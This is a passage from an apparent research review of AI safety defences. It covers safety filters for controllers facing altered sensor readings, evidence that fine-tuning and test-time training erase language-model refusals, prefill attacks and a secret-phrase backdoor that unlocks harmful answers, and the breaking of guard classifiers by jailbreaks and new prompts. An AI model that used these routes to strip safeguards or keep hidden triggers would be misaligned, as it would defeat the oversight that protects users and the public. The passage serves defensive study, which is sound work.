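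They then simulated 100,000 more runs with the same series of commands but different starting positions and disturbances consistent with the same images. The aircraft stayed on the runway in every run. This supports the claim that the filter's commands were safe wherever the aircraft really was, but the runs did not test 100,000 different attacks. Each decision took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, about a third of the 0.1 seconds between commands.

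In a second simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. A standard filter, which treated the estimate as exact, let some of the attacked vehicles leave the safe area, while GUARDIAN kept all of them inside. GUARDIAN was more cautious where the layout of the landmarks made the estimate easier to distort, since the verified range was wider there.

Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three other filters that allow for sensing errors, in a very small test on a system with one position coordinate. With a constant measurement error of 0.1, two of the others kept the system safe but were more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the third let it cross the lower limit. With an error of 0.2, all three lost their guarantees, while GUARDIAN still kept the system safe. The other three filters were not designed to resist attacks.

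GUARDIAN's guarantee covers only attacks up to a strength, ε, that the designer chooses in advance. A larger ε gives wider ranges, so the filter intervenes more often and the aircraft is more likely to be in a situation that the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee also assumes that the network's ordinary error stays within its measured bound, which might not hold in new weather or on a new runway. The advance calculation grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe the system, and the taxiing aircraft needs only three.

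### Shields built from limited data

GUARDIAN assumes a limit on how far a sensor reading can be wrong, while other recent shields estimate how often it is wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* has the vision system return a set of possible states instead of one, and uses labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that this guarantee can fail if the agent visits different states from those in the examples.

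They estimate a separate error rate for each state instead, and give it as a range because the examples are limited. Their shield uses these ranges and the observations so far to calculate a range for the probability of each possible state. Suppose an aircraft should not turn left if it is already at the left edge, and the probability that it is there lies between 5% and 15%. The probability that turning left is safe is then between 85% and 95%. If the shield requires at least 90%, it blocks the turn because the probability could be as low as 85%. A shield that used the middle value of 10% for the probability of being at the edge would allow the turn.

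In four simulated tasks, including aircraft taxiing, Scarbro and Mangal's shield and its variants were safer than existing methods, but the version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest tasks. The ranges come from ordinary errors, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who causes particular errors far more often than they occur naturally.

A shield's model of the environment can be uncertain in the same way. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of each outcome from samples. If an action causes no accidents in 10 trials, the best single estimate of its risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends to 31%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the interval extends only to 0.4%. Their shield assumes the worst probabilities within such intervals.

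In three simulated environments, shields built on single estimates often fell short of the required safety level when samples were few. The robust shields met that level but earned less reward, and with very few samples it was sometimes impossible to build one. With more samples, their reward approached that of a shield built on the exact probabilities. This method handles uncertainty about the environment, but it needs accurate readings of the current state.

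### The comparison nobody has run

None of these studies tests a penalty-trained policy and a filter on the same task under the same attack. Liu and colleagues attacked trained policies without filters, while Rober and colleagues protected a steering formula that was not trained for safety. The two values of ε are not comparable because one limits changes to a robot's measured state and the other limits changes to pixels.

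A fair test would compare at least four controllers on the same task: an ordinary penalty-trained policy, a policy trained against attacks, a reward-only policy with a standard filter, and the same reward-only policy with a filter that allows for altered readings. The researchers would have to specify which sensors the attacker controls and whether the filter has its own sensors. They would also have to give the training and filtering approaches similar information, which the insulin study did not clearly do.

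A robustness test should use an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. Wang and colleagues argue that a test with a fixed attack can't show that a defence is robust against an adaptive attacker. For a filtered agent, the attacker should search for sensor readings that get an unsafe action past the filter. Two of the older attacks that Fan and colleagues used for comparison take account only of the policy, so they may make a filtered controller look safer than it is.

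Tests also need a careful measure of harm. In one of Fan and colleagues' drone tasks, stronger attacks ended most episodes early, which lowered the total measured harm per episode even though the harm per step nearly tripled. A count of violations also doesn't reflect their severity. Suppose the speed limit is 1.5 and a filter keeps the measured speed below 1.45 because it assumes an error of at most 0.05. If the attacker can shift the reading by 0.10, the true speed can reach 1.55. Each step at that speed would count as one violation, the same as a step at twice the limit, so the test should also record how far each controller exceeds the limit as the attack gets stronger.

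## Safety after a language model or its guard is fine-tuned

The attackers in the previous section changed what a policy observed but not its weights. Companies that use language models often change the weights directly by fine-tuning them. A bank, for example, might train a finished chat model further on its own customer-service conversations. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that store the model's safety training, but it leaves a separate filter unchanged.

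Each fine-tuning example consists of a prompt x and a desired answer y. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the sum, over all the examples, of

−log p_θ(y | x)

which makes the desired answers more probable. If all the examples are about bank accounts, nothing in this sum depends on how the model answers a request for help with a weapon. The bank is in a similar position to someone who continues training a robot with λ at zero, except that the robot's reward favoured the shortcut through the hazard zone, while the bank's examples don't favour harmful answers. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether the refusals will survive. In experiments, many of them don't.

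### How many refusals disappear

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had published. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score.

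| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience, none of them harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary requests and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary requests and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

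The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. The third row shows the worst result across several training lengths.

Training on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents, and OpenAI's screening of training data did not block them. The last two rows matter more for a company like the bank, because nobody in those cases intended harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose what it learned in safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless. The second explanation fits Alpaca well, because nearly every example in a collection of that kind shows a model fulfilling a request.

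More recently, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on school-level maths problems, some of which they replaced with unsafe examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common, low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Before fine-tuning, 2.4% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with two methods designed to preserve safety.

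| Unsafe examples in the data | Ordinary LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 34.0% | 15.8% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 20.8% | 2.4% |

Fine-tuning on clean maths problems made the model somewhat less safe, and making one example in twenty unsafe had a much larger effect. The drop at 15% is probably chance variation in one training run, so small differences between rows mean little. With 10% unsafe examples, ordinary LoRA also raised the rate from 4.8% to 30.0% in Qwen-2-7B and from 2.0% to 50.0% in Gemma-2-9B. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading models, which may lose more or less of their safety training under the same fine-tuning.

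### Models that train on each request

Fine-tuning normally ends before a model goes into use. In test-time training, a newer technique for improving results on hard problems, the model takes a few training steps on each request before it answers, then discards the changes. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) measured how this affects safety in seven models with published weights in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*. They sampled ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if at least one of the ten was harmful.

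In the mildest version, the model trained only on the wording of the request. With LoRA, the average success rate across models rose from 4% to 17%. When training changed all the weights, it rose from 2% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2% to 24% for Llama 3 8B. The rates for the two largest models barely changed. Llama 3 70B went from 4% to 8% at most, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its original 2%. However, Antonelli and colleagues note that settings tuned for large models might do more damage.

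The figures for single models come from whichever number of training steps did the most harm, so they overstate the typical effect. Gemma 7B went from 10% to 18% after one step but was at 6% after two. The test used only 50 requests, so the 8-point rise is a difference of four requests.

Larger size gave a model much less protection when the attacker also supplied the training data. Attacks with two kinds of hostile data had average success rates of 95% and 93%, and against each of the two largest models, one of the two kinds succeeded at least 94% of the time. The attack also worked on a 120-billion-parameter model through a commercial fine-tuning service, for less than two dollars.

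Antonelli and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned too heavily on one request can produce nonsense, which automatic judges sometimes count as harmful. Without a separate check for valid answers, the judges overestimated success by up to 13 percentage points. The same problem could affect other fine-tuning studies.

As a defence, they propose that the provider keep a private set of harmful answers and compare the probability the model assigns to them before and after it trains on a request. If those answers become much more probable, the provider flags the request. This caught their basic attacks with few false alarms, but they don't expect it to stop an attacker who adapts to it. The check is a form of external enforcement applied to training.

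### Why so little training is enough

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. According to one explanation, safety training mostly changes the first few words. The chance of a harmful answer is then roughly

P(cooperative opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose safety training has cut the first factor to 2% and left the second at 90%. Their product is 1.8%, so the model looks safe. If fine-tuning then raises the first factor to 60%, the product rises to 54%, even though the model has learned nothing new about causing harm.

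The hostile data of Antonelli and colleagues contained only the openings of cooperative answers, with no harmful content after them, and this explanation predicts that the openings would be enough. Evidence also comes from a current model whose weights were not changed. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this large Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its answer.

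A second explanation is that fine-tuning disrupts how the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each layer of the network represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones along only a few directions in that space, any training that disturbs those directions will damage its refusals. Both explanations could be true, since those directions could be what triggers a refusal in the opening words of a response.

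GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, offers a partial test of the second explanation. It records the activations (the lists of numbers) that a few hundred harmful prompts produce at each layer, and finds the directions that none of them use. A mathematical operation called a projection then restricts the added weights so that they respond only to those unused directions. If X stands for the recorded activations, W′ for the frozen weights, BA for the added weights and P for the projection, then

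(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

whatever values training gives to B and A. Suppose a layer receives just two numbers, and harmful prompts always produce pairs such as (3, 0) and (5, 0). Fine-tuning adds weights of 0.4 and 0.7. Without the projection, the layer's output for the first harmful prompt changes by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The projection sets the first added weight to zero, so the output for both harmful prompts stays exactly the same. An ordinary prompt that produces (2, 1) still changes the output by 0.7, so the model can learn its new task.

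GuardSpace also has a simpler component, which freezes the parts of the original weights that respond most strongly to harmful prompts and starts training from the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately, with 10% unsafe examples. Freezing alone left the share of harmful answers at 52.0%, hardly better than the 56.0% of ordinary LoRA. The projection alone reduced it to 5.2%, and both together to 3.6%. The network's response to harmful prompts therefore has to stay fixed. Freezing the weights that matter most for safety isn't enough, because training can change the remaining weights in ways that counteract them.

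The projection also protected against malicious prompts that Zhang and colleagues had not used to build it, provided they had used enough prompts. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were harmful, and with more than about 220, between 4% and 6% were. This suggests that harmful prompts share many of their internal features, as the second explanation requires. It doesn't show that only a few directions matter, because the projection protects every direction that any sampled prompt uses. The equation also doesn't cover a prompt that uses other directions, as an unusually disguised request might.

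Keeping the model safe did not make it worse at maths. The GuardSpace model solved 28.0% of the problems, compared with 23.8% after ordinary LoRA and 13.8% before fine-tuning. AsFT, which only penalizes changes in directions it identifies as harmful, did equally well on clean data, but its model gave more harmful answers as the share of unsafe examples grew.

### Fine-tuning the guard

A guard model is usually also a trained language model, so fine-tuning could weaken it in the same way. A company might fine-tune its guard to teach it the vocabulary of medicine or law, for example. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords that indicate a refusal.

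| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after fine-tuning | Refusals after fine-tuning with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| LlamaGuard | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Hossain and colleagues attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to specialization. A guard performs a single task, so it may concentrate its safety knowledge in a few directions, which makes it efficient but easy to damage.

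The proposed repair acts during fine-tuning. It measures how far the guard's activations on a set of harmful and harmless prompts have moved from their original values, counting only the directions that matter most for telling the two apart. Training then minimizes

task error + λ × movement

As in penalty training, λ sets the strength of the penalty on movement, but here λ changes with how much reducing the movement conflicts with reducing the task error. Every 20 steps, the procedure compares the weight changes that would serve each goal and calculates their similarity s, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). It then moves λ 5% of the way toward a target of λ × (1 − s/2). If λ is 0.1 and the goals conflict completely (s = −1), the target is 0.15 and λ rises to 0.1025.

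The size of the damage is uncertain, partly because the test is a poor measure of a guard's work. A guard labels prompts, but the test is a keyword search for refusals. LlamaGuard scored only 5% before fine-tuning, with 90% of its outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying, and its score rose after the training that supposedly damaged it. The test also used only 20 prompts, so the difference between 5% and 15% is two prompts.

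Alpaca is also an odd choice of training data for a guard. It consists of requests and answers, so it trains the guard to answer prompts instead of labelling them. A company adapting its guard to medicine would more likely use labelled medical prompts, which might damage the guard less.

After fine-tuning, all of Granite Guardian's outputs were ambiguous, and the measured distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. The training may have broken the model completely, which would be a serious failure but easy to notice.

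A second test of WildGuard, on four established sets of harmful prompts, gives better evidence. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the repair, although the judge was another guard model, LlamaGuard. Together, the results make it likely that careless fine-tuning can weaken a guard, but they don't establish that guards are more fragile than chat models.

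A developer can avoid this risk by leaving the guard's weights unchanged while fine-tuning the chat model, or by retesting the guard on labelled prompts after every change. An unchanged guard can still fail on new kinds of prompts. A filter made of fixed rules, like the water-tank shield, has no trained weights for fine-tuning to weaken.

### Who holds the weights

When a company fine-tunes a closed model, it uploads its examples and the provider does the training. The provider keeps the weights and can run the same guard on the fine-tuned model, but the guard then has more harmful answers to catch. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised the number of worst answers per 1,000 harmful requests from 55 to 318. A guard that stops 90% of them would miss about 32 instead of about 6.

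The provider can also protect the model during fine-tuning by using a method such as GuardSpace or by adding refusal examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such examples to their 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding them to the Alpaca dataset reduced the rate from 31.8% to about 20%. In both cases, the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

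Testing a model after fine-tuning can miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they included a secret phrase. On the standard test, 4.2% of its answers were rated most harmful, so an inspector might have approved it. With the phrase added, 63.3% were. A permanent guard on the model's outputs has an advantage here because it checks the answers that the phrase brings out, while someone testing the model before release would have to guess the phrase.

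Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, doesn't have to keep any of these protections. A bank that runs such a model on its own servers will probably add a guard to avoid harmful answers. A user who wants those answers can leave out the guard and fine-tune the refusals away, and the developer can't recall the copies. TechInformed reported that in a test of the open-weight model Kimi K3 by US and UK agencies, the model's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit software flaws. The public versions of the closed models in the same comparison run behind additional safeguards that their providers control.

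### Removing the knowledge before training

Safety training changes how likely a model is to use the knowledge in its weights. A developer who can't control what happens to the weights could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing material related to biological weapons from the training text, then training 6.9-billion-parameter language models on it from scratch.

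Their filtering pipeline works on training data, unlike the filters discussed so far. It sends every document with two or more terms from a list to a trained classifier, which decides whether to remove it. The pipeline used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training data.

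To measure dangerous knowledge safely, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so they corrected it. In one corrected version, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and showed no measurable loss of general ability.

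O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered model circuit breaking, a later form of safety training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. It suppressed the harmful knowledge about as well as filtering the training data did. But when they fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia text, the circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models had never learned the harmful material, so harmless fine-tuning couldn't uncover it as it can when safety training has only suppressed it.

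Fine-tuning on the removed subject is a harder test because it teaches the missing material directly. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). That was more than ten times as much as models protected by later safety training could withstand. But each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, so a well-funded group could do much more fine-tuning.

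The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may gain little from the model's help. For a closed model, the weakness could be useful, because a provider could give trusted researchers access to a restricted library and keep it from everyone else.

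The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a related approach on a much larger model in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights. In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

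When the material was removed probably explains part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues removed theirs from the start of training. Moonshot AI removed security material from two later stages and kept the general programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it started from a model that already had some hacking ability.

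How well removing training material works also depends on the ability being removed. A model can't easily work out a particular fact about a virus that it has never read, but if it understands programs well, it can work out how to break them. Removing hacking material may therefore never lower hacking ability very far unless the developer accepts a model that is worse at programming. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can also add the missing material back. The rise from 33.3% to 90.5% came from further training of K3, though Moonshot had far more computing power for it than most users would.

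## Classifiers around chatbots facing attackers and new prompts

Unlike Moonshot AI, the US company Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on its own servers, so it can check every conversation with guard models. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues described guards designed to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a safety-trained model answers what it would normally refuse. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

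### From written rules to a trained classifier

The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what is permitted and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests on every topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs then translate and reword these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks and invent new attacks. Sharma and colleagues added ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tuned two language models on the result.

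One of these classifiers checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a threshold.

The permitted list keeps the classifiers from treating every mention of chemistry as dangerous. To cover a new danger, developers can edit the lists, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the chatbot. But when the system is running, the classifiers apply what they learned from the examples rather than the written rules themselves, so they may misjudge requests unlike those examples.

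### What human attackers achieved

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype chatbot guarded by classifiers. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of their attempts combined.

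An attacker who can get a detailed answer to six out of ten questions may still be unlikely to get every answer a long process requires. If a process has ten steps, and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, which they call illustrative. It probably understates the attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who is blocked at one step can look for that answer elsewhere.

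A classifier can correctly flag harmful text and still fail to block it. In one reported attack that at first seemed completely successful, the classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. That version covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider list of dangers, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The testers never attacked the improved version, so their thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38-point figure apply to different systems.

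### The same model with and without classifiers

Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests on two sets of prompts to separate the effect of the classifiers from that of safety training. One set was a random sample of what the human testers had sent to the prototype. The other contained jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, including 5,681 that used methods left out of the classifiers' training data. The table shows the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

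| Prompts | No safety training | Safety training only | Safety training and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the human test | 16% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Jailbreaks left out of training | Nearly all, by selection | 86% | Less than 5% |

The rates in the first row are low because many testers had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unprotected model's answer was no longer harmful. The rates in the second row are high because Sharma and colleagues discarded every attempt that failed against a model without safety training, so an attacker using a random jailbreak should not expect to succeed 86% of the time. In both rows, safety training stopped only about one in seven or eight of the attacks that worked on an unprotected model, and the classifiers stopped most of the rest.

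This comparison puts safety training at a disadvantage. People had developed many of the jailbreaks against safety-trained models, and attacks that failed would rarely have become known. The classifiers were also trained on thousands of generated attacks on these topics, while the comparison included no chatbot trained to refuse them. The team chose the blocking thresholds using its own collection of jailbreaks, which may slightly overstate the classifiers' performance. Even so, the drop from 86% to under 5% is too large for these choices to explain fully, and it occurred on methods the classifiers had not been trained on.

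### What the successor changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that got past both classifiers because neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. These attacks also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two suggests that a better attack might reduce performance less.

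Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This raised the cost of running the guards by 50%, so the team added a cheap first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's own activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

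z = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations at the current token, w the weights and b a constant. A higher z means the probe is more confident that the conversation is harmful. The chatbot has already computed a, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

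Training the probe posed a problem, because each example has a single label for the whole conversation. If a harmful answer opens with a harmless paragraph, ordinary training pushes the probe to call that paragraph harmful too, even though many harmless answers begin the same way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position t in the text by

exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions and τ was set to 1. If an answer had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 2, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. The harmless opening then hardly affects training. The team also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

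If the probe flags a conversation, a separate classifier reads it, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe's errors tend to differ from a classifier's. About 5.5% of real traffic reached the separate classifier.

Paid testers attacked four versions, this time with eight questions. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

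| System | Cost relative to the older design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly requires less added computation than the earlier one. Anthropic puts the increase at about 1%, which fits with 3.5% of the earlier 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final version, down from 0.073% when they measured the older design themselves. They compare the 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger. These rates include requests that the system was right to refuse, so they don't show how often it refused wrongly.

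The gain in robustness is less certain for any single version. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, but the difference could easily be luck. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the older rate, and that difference is less likely to be luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak of the final version in about 1,700 hours. However, experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version that lacked the probe. A paid contest can therefore miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped attacker would find.

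Unlike a fully separate guard, the probe uses the chatbot's own activations. Fine-tuning the chatbot changes those activations, so the probe would probably need retraining each time the chatbot's weights changed.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, bypassed the safeguards of every system it examined for its 2025 trends report. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours (UKTN, 2025). In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

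For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It attacked all four under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000, while less than $300 was enough for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI tested complete products, so these costs reflect safety training and filters together, but they do show that protection can vary widely among chatbots with safeguards.

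### Ten open guards and 145 new prompts

Companies that run open-weight chatbots usually need a guard they can download. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten such guards from developers including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Young counted how often each guard correctly classified 1,445 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts. The other 145 were new, and many of them presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research.

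Young's main result is that Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. But about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that allowed every prompt would be right only on the harmless ones, so its scores on the two sets would differ by about 32 points.

Young also reports each guard's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, so the effect of the mixture can be removed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those totals, and they are ranges because Young does not report the results for the ten harmless new prompts separately.

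| Guard | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
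| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

For Qwen3Guard, the gap survives the correction at 53 to 62 points. The other two guards with high public scores also did much worse on new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B is a different case. Its reported gap of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mixture, and it caught about one harmful prompt in five in both sets. (Young's breakdown leaves out the tenth guard, a community version of LlamaGuard that caught 4.5% of harmful prompts overall.)

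With only 145 new prompts, each score on that set has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is too small to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points, but large enough to make the ranking of guards with similar scores unreliable. Some attack categories had only ten prompts.

Young suggests that the guards had overfitted, meaning that they had learned the style of public test prompts instead of what makes a request harmful. Another possibility is contamination, in which the test prompts were in a guard's training data, though Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this. Contamination may not be the whole explanation, because publication alone evidently didn't make prompts easy to catch. Averaged over all ten guards, the error rate was between 55% and 57% on two of the public collections of jailbreaks, and was low only on the third, a well-known benchmark called JailbreakBench.

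The new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote them to be difficult, and the correct verdict is sometimes debatable. For example, guards tend to miss a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information. A guard built to catch weapons instructions might reasonably let that through. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the guards' developers might have disagreed with them. To separate the explanations, someone could write new prompts in the style of the public ones. If the guards caught those, the problem would be the unfamiliar style or difficulty, and if they missed them, memorization would be the likelier cause.

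Two guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young found these cases with an automated search for long conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand. Both guards are fine-tuned language models, and Young attributes the answers to certain prompts bringing back the behaviour of the underlying general assistant. The guards behaved like those that fine-tuning damaged in Hossain and colleagues' tests, but here nobody had altered the weights. Whether this harms anyone depends on the surrounding software. If the software only looks for a verdict, the user never sees the guard's answer, but the software still needs a rule for handling a missing verdict.

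Missing verdicts also affect the scores. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap in the table, and Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard against new attacks. But it caught 49.9% of harmful prompts, explicitly allowed 12.5%, and seems to have given no usable verdict on the remaining 38% or so. Software that blocked every request without a clear verdict would make this guard look much safer, but would also refuse more harmless requests.

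### When the filter meets unfamiliar requests

Young's results and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. Young didn't test commercial classifiers, and Anthropic's guards cover a few kinds of weapons, while the open guards have to recognize many kinds of harm. But both kinds of filter are trained networks, and what they block depends on their training examples. Distribution shift can therefore weaken them, just as it weakened the insulin policies trained on one patient.

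The results probably differ largely because of how varied the training data was. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caught more attacks with larger models, more training data, and more kinds of rewording in that data. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on methods left out of training. In Young's study, the smaller guard in a family twice beat the larger one, so size alone doesn't seem to help. A developer that controls its own service can also see new attacks and retrain. Anthropic had to retrain within days of releasing its next major model.

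### Claude Fable 5

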